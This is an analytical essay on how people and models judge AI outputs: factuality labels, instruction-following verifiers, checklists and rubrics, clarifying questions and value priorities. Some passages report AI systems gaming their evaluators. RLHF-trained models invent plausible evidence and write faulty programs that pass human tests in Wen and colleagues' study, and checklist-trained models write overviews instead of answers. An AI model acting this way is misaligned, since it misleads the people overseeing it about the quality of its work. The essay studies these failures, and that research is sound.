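Researchers test these systems against labels from people, who are easily swayed by tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The crowdworkers missed errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They thought the unsure answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer.

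The crowdworkers also had trouble separating factual accuracy from other qualities. When shown an answer to a different prompt, they correctly marked it as irrelevant but also marked it as less factual. A separate group gave each answer one overall score. Refusing to answer lowered that score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such scores would give little weight to accuracy.

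Inattention explains some of these failures. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports that only 24% of crowdworkers passed an attention check designed to be easy, while two language models passed it. More careful annotators also miss errors. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), researchers reviewed possible errors suggested by a language model and found factual inconsistencies in 128 of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled consistent.

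Expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on their own fields. The researchers included some hidden test claims whose answers they already knew, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. About four in five of the test claims were unsupported, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored about 80%.

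The specialists then reviewed verdicts and evidence from three increasingly capable AI agents, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. They adopted a correct verdict they had previously missed in 22.4% of the decisions tallied and gave up a correct verdict for a wrong one in 2.8%, so they weren't simply deferring. The researchers had made most of the hidden errors by altering real sentences, and naturally occurring errors may be easier or harder to spot. Even so, better evidence removed most of the mistakes, as one would expect if they were failures of comprehension.

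Training can also make errors harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes more convincing:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
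|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more plausible evidence for wrong answers and argued for those answers more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the human judges wrote.

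In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how much this reveals about ordinary RLHF. They report that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model never saw the stories. A model trained this way can learn to sound convincing but has little chance of learning to answer correctly. When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%.

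The original team replied that the limits were deliberate, because people in a hurry don't read everything either. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human tests. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose, so the shortened stories don't account for the whole difference. The human results are still evidence about models whose judge can't see the source, but only weak evidence about training in which the judge can check an answer against the text.

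### Entailments that stay in dispute

More evidence and more time don't settle every disagreement about whether a source supports a claim. Suppose the source reads "Stopping suddenly can cause dizziness, anxiety and poor sleep in some people", and the claim is "Stopping suddenly is dangerous." Two readers can both understand the source, yet one thinks the claim follows and the other thinks these symptoms are unpleasant but not dangerous.

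Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, found that raters' disagreements about what can be inferred from a text are often more than noise. The disagreements persisted when the researchers collected more ratings and when they changed how much context the raters saw. If the raters had merely been careless, more ratings should have revealed one clear answer with scattered mistakes.

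How much checkers disagree depends on the material. Two freelancers checking the same biographies for Min and colleagues agreed on 88% to 96% of facts. The two researchers who labelled claims for Amatya and colleagues agreed on 78%, with a kappa of 0.50, and both thought that 24 of the 300 items weren't claims. Even biographies contain debatable statements. Five of PerplexityAI's 30 unsupported claims were subjective. One of these, copied from a journalist, was that an actor's achievements would prove as heroic as his characters'.

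These cases don't fit neatly under either comprehension or values. Fully informed readers still differ, so comprehension alone doesn't settle the matter, but they may just be drawing the boundary of a word like "dangerous" in different places rather than weighing one good against another. A rule can make their labels agree, as when Roit and colleagues told raters to reject any slight deviation. Whether a strict rule is better than a lenient one depends on what the labels are for.

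### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science have long argued over whether accepting a factual claim involves a value judgment. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that it does. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should require stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. If he is right, anyone who marks a claim "supported" has made a value judgment.

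Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let the people who act on it choose the threshold. A factual judge could likewise report that a claim has an 80% chance of being true and let a developer decide whether that is enough.

A reward from one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues tested shows how well the two jobs can separate. The model gets 2 points for a correct answer, loses 1 for a wrong answer and gets 1 for declining to answer. If its chance of being right is p, the expected reward for answering is

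2p - (1 - p) = 3p - 1

Suppose a correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong answer loses 1, and declining earns 1. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected reward for answering is 3p - 1, which exceeds the reward for declining when p is above 2/3. If a wrong answer lost 7 points instead, the expected reward would be 9p - 7, and answering would be better only when p is above 8/9. A model that is 80% sure of a dose should answer under the 1-point penalty and decline under the 7-point penalty. Its estimate of the evidence is the same in both cases, and only the threshold changes with the penalty, as Jeffrey's reply requires.

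A verifier's probabilities are also useful in training. Magomere and colleagues compared a reward based only on whether the verifier's final verdict was right with one based on the Brier score, the squared gap between a probability and the outcome. Giving a false claim a 0.9 probability of being true incurs a penalty of 0.81, while giving it 0.6 incurs a penalty of 0.36. In a version trained without the larger model's examples or the quality checklist, switching to the Brier score raised macro-F1 from 70.86% to 72.71% on biographies and from 58.94% to 64.94% on general questions. Both results on general questions were still below the untrained model's 68.57%, so the better reward didn't make up for the missing examples and checklist.

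Rudner had anticipated a reply like Jeffrey's. He argued that to report a probability of 0.8 is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, and a judge can always ask whether the evidence for that is good enough. In practice, the judge has to decide when to stop looking for evidence. The checking agent in *DeepFact* was 83.4% accurate at $1.16 per claim when it checked claims one at a time, and 76.3% accurate at $0.21 per claim when it checked them in groups of ten. The extra 95 cents per claim is easier to justify for a drug dose than for a film credit, because a mistake about the dose could do more harm.

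This objection shows that values help determine how long to search, but not that they determine how well the evidence already found supports an answer. Two judges with the same documents should give similar probabilities even if one of them would have searched longer. A judge can also report how much it searched along with its estimate. Jeffrey's reply therefore still holds for most of the factual judgment, as long as the probabilities are sound. If a model assigns 95% to claims that are true only 70% of the time, a developer who sets a 90% threshold will let through far more errors than intended.

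### The severity of an error

The probability that a claim is false doesn't measure how much the error would matter. If an answer contains dates, doses and other claims, a developer could give each dose a larger weight and score the answer by dividing the weight of its supported claims by the total weight of all its claims.

| Weight of each dose claim (all others count 1) | Score if both dates are wrong | Score if both doses are wrong |
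|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.29 |

Evidence can inform these weights but can't settle them, as with the weights on protection and respect. Pharmacologists can estimate the harm from a wrong dose, but they have no method for deciding how many people misled about a date would be as bad as one person poisoned.

How severe an error is also depends on whose losses count. *Real-World Summarization* treats claims that nobody can check as having a higher business impact, but that measures severity for the company, and a customer might rate it differently. Severity can also affect which claims get checked. Huang and colleagues' specialists couldn't verify every sentence in a long report, so the researchers selected claims partly by importance and risk, which made errors that seemed minor less likely to reach a judge.

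## Judging whether an answer does what was asked

A word counter can catch the 150-word answer about antidepressants, but checking other requests requires the judge to understand more of the text. If a user wants a summary that covers both sides of a dispute, the judge has to recognise the two sides. If someone has just bought their first houseplant and asks how often to water it, an answer full of horticultural terms wouldn't give them what they wanted, even though they didn't ask for plain language.

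### Constraints that code can check

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, listed 25 kinds of instruction that code can check, including word limits, banned words and required closing phrases. Their test, IFEval, has 541 prompts that each contain at least one such instruction. For each kind, they wrote a short program that checks whether an answer follows the instruction.

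Even these checks can give wrong results. One prompt tells the model to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts that sentence in bold, the added asterisks make an exact comparison fail. Zhou and colleagues added a looser check that removes formatting marks, the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:"), the last line, or any combination of these, and passes the answer if any version passes. This prevents harmless wrapping from causing a failure, but it also lets through some answers that should fail. For example, an answer that is over its word limit may pass once its first line is removed. In 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions under the strict check and 85.4% under the loose one.

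Developers can also use verifiers as a training reward. In *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), which describes how a reasoning model was built, an answer gets a reward of 1 if it passes every check for its prompt and 0 otherwise. One prompt asks for tips on managing stress during a pandemic, in at least three bullet points and fewer than 100 words. The verifier receives only the names of the two checks and the numbers 3 and 100, so three short bullet points about football would get the full reward. IFEval's bullet check requires an exact number of bullet points. Unless the developers changed it, an answer with four bullet points that did what the prompt asked would get 0. In both cases the program runs correctly, and the mistake comes from translating the request into checks, which requires understanding the request.

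### Requirements a reader must recognise

When a requirement needs a reader to check it, experts can agree closely, at least in clear cases. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. Experts agreed on 94% of the pairs. In two earlier datasets of general preferences, human agreement was 66% and 63%. If chance agreement is 50%, these three figures correspond to kappas of about 0.88, 0.32 and 0.26.

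This is roughly what should happen if checking whether an answer follows instructions is a matter of comprehension. But the researchers examined every pair and changed or discarded those where neither answer was objectively better. The 94% therefore shows that experts agree when one answer is clearly better, but it is little evidence of how often that is the case in ordinary pairs.

Most of the pairs were also traps. For 134 of them, the researchers paired a well-written answer to a similar but different instruction with a plainer answer to the actual instruction. GPT-4 chose correctly on 93.5% of the ordinary pairs but only 73.1% of the traps. When Zeng and colleagues added a few rules to its prompt, including one to prioritize whether an answer carries out the instruction, its accuracy on the traps rose to 80.8%. GPT-4 is an old model now, but the experiment shows that some of its errors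 came from misreading and others from not knowing that following the instruction should count for more than a polished style.

### Checklists and rubrics

For requirements that code can't check, developers often split the request into smaller questions and have a model answer each one. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applies this to 130,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots. A 72-billion-parameter model reads a request and several answers of varying quality, then writes yes-or-no questions that cover the ways an answer could fail and gives each question a weight of up to 100. For the request "make a sentence with 'dense'", one question was whether the text contains the word (weight 100), and the other was whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence (weight 75).

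The same model then grades each answer on each question 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the method takes the mean. If code can check a question exactly, the model also writes a verifier, and the method averages the verifier's grade with the model's mean grade. An answer's final score is the weighted average of its grades across the questions.

Combining a code check with a model that reads the answer helps because they make different mistakes. One model, asked to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, produced a jumble of several languages. The code check gave it 100, and the model answering the checklist gave it 0. The 72-billion-parameter model also gave it 100 when grading it overall without a checklist.

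The paper defines an acceptable answer as one that passes every question, but a weighted average doesn't enforce this. For the "dense" request, an incoherent string of words that includes "dense" would score 57, while a perfect sentence without the word would score 43.

To test the method, the researchers used the scores to pick the better answer in each pair and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the results. They also trained it on preferences from other sources:

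| Source of the preferences | InFoBench: requirements met | FollowBench: all constraints met | AlpacaEval: wins against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 78.1% | 71.4% | 33.5% |
| Checklists | 84.1% | 75.3% | 36.2% |
| Same judge, one overall grade | 76.1% | 70.3% | 28.8% |
| Skywork, a leading reward model | 82.0% | 69.5% | 44.8% |

The checklist and overall-grade rows use the same judge, so the judge's knowledge can't explain the difference. Asking it about separate requirements made its labels more useful. The comparison with the reward model is more mixed. InFoBench and FollowBench score answers requirement by requirement, which suits a model trained on checklists, and the reward model did much better on AlpacaEval, which tests general conversation.

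In early versions of the training, models also sometimes satisfied the checklist by writing an overview of the response they would give instead of the response itself. The researchers prevented this by adding a catch-all question to every checklist, which asks whether the answer addresses the request directly and suits its context, for example in how formal or friendly it is. An implied requirement, such as the houseplant owner's need for plain language, may have no question of its own. In that case only the catch-all, the vaguest question on the list, covers it.

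In medicine and science, the lists tend to be longer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and label them by importance. An essential criterion has a weight of 1, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a common pitfall 0.9. An LLM judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

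Suppose a rubric has two essential criteria, one important and one optional, for a total weight of 3. An answer that meets only the two essential criteria scores 2/3, and so does an answer that misses one essential criterion but meets everything else. Whether those answers deserve a tie depends on the weights. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and letting it choose a single grade. This worked somewhat better overall, but nobody can see how the judge weighed the criteria.

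They tested several versions on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians. When the judge simply graded each answer during training, the trained model scored 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric written without a reference answer raised it to 32.0%. A rubric based on a reference answer did best, at 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% from rubrics written by people. So criteria and expert knowledge each helped, and combining them helped more. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than lists written for each prompt because it missed what particular requests needed.

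HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, and the experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* showed that a model can gain on one set of criteria while losing on another. These gains are better evidence that rubrics can teach a model to meet listed requirements than that its answers improved in unlisted ways. Rubrics can still be useful even where code can check the result. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, points out that checking a final answer does not assess the quality of the reasoning behind it.

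### Physicians judging one criterion at a time

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a single HealthBench criterion, which suggests that splitting a judgment into criteria doesn't reduce it to comprehension alone. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 such decisions by 186 physicians and found that they split on 22.5% of cases. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement of about 65%. Kappa is therefore a little under 0.4, no better than the early RLHF teams got when they asked annotators for one overall preference.

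Differences in strictness between physicians explain little of the variation in their verdicts. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of it, the criterion being applied accounted for 15.8%, and the other 81.8% was specific to the case. Some of that 81.8% may come from physicians being inconsistent with themselves, but none graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked at the same borderline biopsies twice agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

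It can also be difficult to decide how explicitly an answer has to say something. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compares two groups of physicians, each of which made 82,500 decisions about answers to Chinese medical cases. Many of the hard cases were answers that seemed broadly plausible but left a follow-up plan or the threshold for emergency care implicit. If an answer advises the patient to "go to hospital if it gets worse", one physician might count the threshold as covered, while another might want the answer to specify how much worse. A more precise criterion would lead them to agree, but someone would have to decide how precise an answer needs to be.

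LLM judges now agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the open model Gemma-4-31B reached a macro-F1 of 0.698 against the HealthBench physicians' labels, while the physicians reached 0.672 against each other's. But LLM judges aren't interchangeable. Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a particular prompt and stricter on HealthBench's 34 broad ones, so no single correction would make their scores match.

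### Right verdicts and the reasons for them

A judge can pick the right answer without noticing what is wrong with the other one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, tested for this with 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, whose annotators had explained their choices. GPT-5 turned the explanations for each comparison into a checklist of three to seven specific points. The researchers then had 19 models choose an answer and list five reasons, and another model scored how many of the checklist points those reasons matched. Each reason could match only one point, so a model couldn't get credit for several points with one broad reason.

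In one comparison, a user asks for advertisements for something called Tips, with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress, and adds "count limit 100". Answer A never mentions Tips, uses hashtags and, according to the annotators, exceeds the limit of 100 characters. Answer B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. The annotators preferred B, as did two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini. The larger model, o3, counted the characters and identified the missing name, and it matched three of the annotators' four points. The smaller model, o3-mini, matched none of them, because it cited B's emoji and its "Under 100 Characters" heading without checking the length of the ads.

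Across the whole test, the two models chose the annotators' preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini's score for reasons was almost 50% lower. Even the best models matched only about 40% of the annotators' points. That figure is hard to interpret without a human comparison, since two careful annotators may also notice different faults. The reasons a model lists may also not be what produced its verdict. Still, a judge that relies on a heading about length is likely to fail when the heading is false.

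Training on verdicts alone made the problem worse. One model matched 25% of the human reasons before training and 21% afterwards. The share of its own reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for matching the human reasons. The share of human reasons matched rose to 37%. The larger of their two models reached 82.0% accuracy on JudgeBench, a separate test of difficult judgments, compared with 75.7% after training on verdicts alone. On creative writing, however, the trained model's match rate was only 1.4 percentage points higher than the starting model's.

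The checklists leave out much of what annotators wrote. The researchers told GPT-5 to remove subjective and vague comments, ignore conflicting statements, and keep only specific faults. For the creative-writing test, they also dropped every example on which annotators disagreed, which reduced 350 examples to 207. If an annotator preferred the your-choice answer about antidepressants because it "respects the user's right to decide", GPT-5 would probably remove that reason, since it is subjective and names no fault. The lists also don't record how much each fault mattered, so they can't explain why B's one omission was better than A's three faults. A judge could match every point and still weigh candour, caution or humour differently from the annotators.

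### When the prompt doesn't settle the question

Another problem with the advertisement example is that "Count limit 100" doesn't specify characters or words. Some of A's ads exceed 100 characters, but all four together total about 65 words. If the user meant words, A stayed within the limit and one of the reasons on the human checklist is wrong. Even a very capable reader can't settle this by rereading the prompt, but the user could easily say which they meant.

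In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what users leave out when they ask AI agents to research a topic and write a report. They collected two weeks of conversations from three junior researchers and found 203 cases in which someone had reworded a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the final version contained information missing from the first. Of these first versions, 45% lacked limits on scope, such as a time or place, 37% lacked precise terminology, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer.

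Next, they removed such details from questions in three existing tests and gave both versions to three agents. In one question, "non-aspirin NSAIDs", a class of drugs, became "pain relievers". Removing even one kind of detail significantly reduced how well the reports met the original need, but there was no significant change in how well the agents' citations supported their claims. An answer can therefore pass the factual check and still miss what the user wanted. Some loss was inevitable, because the graders used the full question and the agents had seen only the shortened one. But the agents seldom asked for the missing detail, even when they noticed something was missing.

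Asking has a cost, so a model needs some way to decide when a question is worthwhile. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use a standard idea from decision theory:

value of a question = expected quality of the best answer after hearing the reply - expected quality of the best answer now

Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance to "count limit 100" meaning characters and a 40% chance to it meaning words. If the right kind of advertisement is worth 1 and the wrong kind 0, guessing characters has an expected value of 0.6. Asking first raises that to 1, a gain of 0.4 minus the burden of the interruption. Asking adds no value if the model can write ads that suit the user under both readings.

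To train a model to ask good questions, the researchers started with detailed descriptions of images, hid some of the details and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The model could question a simulated user, who knew the full description but answered only what was asked. Its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered. In a study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained model helped people match a reference image significantly better, with significantly fewer questions. But those people had a target in front of them. A user who hasn't yet decided between two possibilities has no decision to report, so a question prompts them to make one.

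The form of a clarifying question can also make it less of a burden. *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a test built from conversations, recommends that when a vague question has two or three plausible meanings, the model should briefly answer each and ask which one the user meant. With four to eight meanings, it should just list them, and with more than eight, it should ask an open question.

Annotators usually work from a stored prompt and can't ask anyone what it meant. When the prompt leaves something out, they guess and choose the answer that fits their guess. The physicians grading HealthBench couldn't ask either, and they disagreed more often when context was missing.

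### Rules with evaluative words

A request can be complete and still contain a word that people apply differently. Zhou and colleagues left instructions such as "write with a funny tone" out of IFEval because the standard for meeting them is unclear. Developers and companies write many rules with the same problem, such as bans on obscene or disrespectful replies. One way to apply such a rule is to ask people whether the banned feature is present, then have a program use their answers to decide whether the rule was broken. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gives the same result as asking people directly whether someone broke the rule.

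The researchers wrote four rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a policy on dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for an online forum. Each rule banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal or obscene language in a comment. For each rule they used 2,000 photographs or comments. Twenty people who had not seen the rule said whether each of the three features was present, and a program recorded a violation if a person answered yes to any of them. Another twenty people saw the rule and said whether the photograph or comment violated it.

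Logically, the two methods should agree, but the share of people whose answers produced a violation differed by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and comments and by about 20 for meals and dogs. Most of the difference came from the feature questions producing more violations. The two methods gave significantly different labels to 37.8% of meals, and to 63.3% of the meals that people found hard to classify. For comments, the figure was only 3.5%, which is no more than chance could produce at the significance level the researchers used, although the average difference across all comments was still clear.

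The researchers ruled out several simple explanations for the difference. People judging features might have lacked context, so the researchers told another group, for example, that the clothes were for an office or school. That group's labels still differed from those of the people judging the rule. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it violated it, made no significant difference, and neither did asking about the features before the verdict.

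Some of the gap could come from combining three answers. If a person wrongly says yes to each of the three features 10% of the time, independently, a program that counts any yes as a violation will record a false violation 27% of the time. But combining answers can't easily explain the whole gap, because the people judging features also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often than the people judging violations did.

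The difference between the labels carried over to models trained on them. The researchers trained one set of models on the feature labels and another on the rule labels, then tested both on new items that people had judged against the rule. Models trained on feature labels were less accurate and more often reported violations where people saw none. The drop in accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels. Switching to rule labels helped more than using a larger model. For comments, the switch raised a small language model's accuracy by 5.5 points, while a larger model trained on feature labels was 2.1 points more accurate than the small one trained on the same labels.

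Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a mistake could harm someone. Rudner's argument about evidence works the same way. Suppose a person thinks there is a 60% chance that a dog counts as "large". If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, they should say yes whenever the chance is above 50%. If wrongly declaring a violation is three times as bad as missing one, they should say yes only above 75%. With the same understanding of the dog, they would then call it large but say it doesn't break the rule.

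If this explanation is right, applying a rule isn't pure comprehension, even when everyone has read the rule correctly, because a yes-or-no verdict also depends on a decision about which mistake is worse. Balagopalan and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that normative judgment is holistic and doesn't divide neatly into finding facts and applying a rule. Their experiment doesn't decide between these views, but asking both groups for a probability instead of a yes or no would help. If only the threshold differs, most of the gap should disappear.

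The workers came from one online platform and judged simple rules, so experts applying familiar standards might behave differently. But checklists closely resemble the feature condition. A judge reports whether each quality is present, often without knowing how the report will be used, and a formula turns the reports into a reward. This is harmless when checking a 100-word limit, but people or models asked "Is the tone disrespectful?" may be harsher than they would be if asked whether the reply is disrespectful enough to reject.

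## Weighing one value against another

The two short antidepressant answers tied when the weight on protection was 0.625. A tipping point like this depends on how far each answer leads on its stronger good. Say answer A scores 0.9 on caution and 0.4 on usefulness, while answer B scores 0.5 on caution and 0.8 on usefulness. A wins only if caution carries more than half the weight, because A's lead on caution is exactly as large as B's lead on usefulness:

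tipping weight = usefulness lead / (caution lead + usefulness lead) = 0.4/(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.5

New evidence about the answers can change the weight at which the preference flips, but it can't establish how much weight caution deserves. If A's caution score fell to 0.7, A would win only if caution had more than two thirds of the weight. An answer wins regardless of the weights only if it scores higher on both values.

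A researcher can partly infer an annotator's weights from their choices. An annotator who picks A is choosing as if caution carries more than half the weight. If the same annotator then picks the more useful answer from a pair with a tipping weight of two thirds, their weight for caution lies between one half and two thirds. More pairs could narrow the range further, provided that people chose consistently and every answer could be scored for caution. But the scale for those scores is arbitrary. If the researcher halved all the caution scores, picking A would imply a weight above two thirds instead of one half, even though the annotator had made the same choice.

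### Inferring priorities from labels

Buyl and colleagues get around the problem of scale by dropping the scores. They take one principle at a time and record only which of two answers follows it better, or that neither clearly does. They then sort the pairs of answers into three groups:

- In a consensus, at least one principle favours one answer and no principle favours the other.
- In a conflict, at least two principles favour different answers.
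- In a case of indifference, no principle favours either answer.

They call the latitude annotators have in applying principles "discretion". On their account, annotators have none when the principles agree, must put one principle ahead of another when the principles conflict, and can choose for any reason when the principles favor neither option.

Two measures describe how annotators use this freedom. Arbitrariness is the share of consensus pairs where the annotator picked the answer that the principles went against. Supremacy compares two principles when they conflict. If "avoid harm" and "be helpful" favour different answers in 100 pairs, and annotators pick the less harmful answer in 73 of them, "avoid harm" has a supremacy of 0.73 over "be helpful".

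Priority weights then reduce all these comparisons to one number per principle. They come from the Bradley-Terry formula, with principles in place of answers. If principle C wins a share P of its conflicts with principle D, its lead in weight is

wC - wD = ln(P/(1 - P))

A principle that wins 73% of its conflicts with another therefore has a lead of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. A principle that always won would need an infinite lead. Buyl and colleagues compare such absolute principles to the European ban on torture, which allows no exceptions, whereas freedom of expression can give way to public safety.

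Fitting one number to each principle assumes that priorities form a single scale. If "avoid harm" beats "be helpful" 73% of the time, and "be helpful" beats "protect free speech" 73% of the time, each pair of numbers differs by about 1. The differences add up to about 2, so the formula predicts that "avoid harm" beats "protect free speech" 88% of the time. Annotators might not follow a single scale. Someone could put free speech first on political topics and avoiding harm first on medical ones, and the fitted numbers would average the two.

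To compare two judges, the researchers rank the principles by weight for each judge and count the pairs of principles that the two judges order differently. With 21 principles there are 210 pairs, so a discrepancy of 10% means that the judges order 21 pairs differently. Two random rankings would differ on about half the pairs.

### What the labels showed

The 21 principles are the starting statements of Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which about 1,000 members of the public helped write principles for a language model. GPT-4o judged each pair of answers on each principle in both orders, and the researchers discarded the few verdicts that changed with the order. They used 2,354 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues' dataset, and 16,422 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University.

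Principles conflicted in only about 15% to 20% of pairs, and each principle on its own was neutral in more than half of the pairs. Annotators still went against a consensus among the principles in 28.9% of cases on HH-RLHF. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they did so in 14.4% of cases when giving a general preference, 20.0% when judging only helpfulness, and 14.0% when judging only safety.

In the HH-RLHF conflicts, annotators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, although no principle took priority every time. They gave the lowest priority to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. This ranking probably reflects the task as much as the annotators' own values, because this part of the dataset was about avoiding harm.

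Buyl and colleagues also trained reward models on each dataset, used those reward models to train two small language models, and asked the language models which answer in each pair was better. They asked three large commercial or open models the same question.

| Judge | Against consensus, HH-RLHF | Against consensus, PKU-SafeRLHF | Discrepancy with humans, HH-RLHF | Discrepancy with humans, PKU-SafeRLHF |
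|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3 reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral after RLHF | 9.05% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.67% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.65% | 0.93% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

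The reward models stayed fairly close to the human order of priorities, but the language models trained with them did not. Buyl and colleagues take this as a sign that RLHF may fail to pass human priorities on to the language model. That worry is fair, but RLHF trains a model to write answers that score well, and the researchers tested a different skill, comparing two answers that something else had written. Llama-3 had a discrepancy of 69.0% on HH-RLHF before RLHF and 71.2% after it, so the training barely changed how it judged pairs. A model that goes against a consensus two thirds of the time is also doing worse than chance, which may mean that it is bad at the task rather than that it has unusual values. A more direct test would look at which principles the model's own answers follow.

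### How much the measures can bear

GPT-4o's arbitrariness of less than 1% is circular, as Buyl and colleagues point out. GPT-4o's own judgments on single principles defined the consensus, so the figure shows only that its overall judgments agree with them. A milder version of the same effect may lower the other large models' figures if they interpret principles much as GPT-4o does. These models could also answer that neither response was clearly better, and the measure excludes the pairs where they did. The human datasets generally recorded a choice, so some of the gap between people and models could arise because the measure leaves out the models' close calls.

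Calling more than a quarter of the HH-RLHF labels on consensus pairs "arbitrary" can also mislead, because the annotators may have had good reasons for them. A consensus can consist of a single principle, with the other 20 neutral. If only "avoid professional advice" favours one answer, and only slightly, an annotator who picks the other has gone against just that one principle.

Some of the human departures from the consensus look like noise. The reward models were trained on human labels but went against the consensus less often than people did, by about 6 or 7 percentage points on HH-RLHF. If all the human departures had followed a pattern, a reward model would have tended to learn it, whereas scattered mistakes are much harder to learn. The departures that remain in the reward models, at around 22%, are better candidates for something systematic, such as a value missing from the list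 of principles or a regular mistake by GPT-4o.

One published example shows how leaving out a value can distort the results. A user with no work experience wants to invent some for a résumé to get a job as a lawyer. One reply asks whether the résumé is bad because the user hasn't done the things it claims. The other offers to help fix it. GPT-4o found that "avoid professional advice" and "prioritize common good" favoured the questioning reply, while "be helpful" and "be non-threatening" favoured the offer of help. The human annotator and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the questioning reply, and DeepSeek-V3 chose the offer.

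The obvious objection to helping is that the user wants to deceive an employer, but none of the 21 principles mentions deception. The method therefore attributes the annotator's choice to the principle "avoid professional advice", which was probably not the annotator's reason. It also records four wins from this one choice, because each of the two principles on the winning side beats each of the two on the losing side. A list with several overlapping principles, such as "value human equality", "respect human rights" and "support marginalized groups", will turn many single choices into several wins each.

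In another example, the conflict is mainly about facts rather than values. A user asks whether people are still trying to convict Donald Trump for inciting a riot. One reply claims that the question is too broad to answer, and the other that the Justice Department is suing him for inciting riots, which is false. The annotator chose the evasive reply. An annotator who knew the facts would have had reason to reject the false reply however they ranked the principles, yet the method counts the choice as a loss for "be obedient". Checking facts before looking for value conflicts would remove cases like this, though none of the 21 principles is simply "be accurate". The closest is to provide information only when very confident that it's valid.

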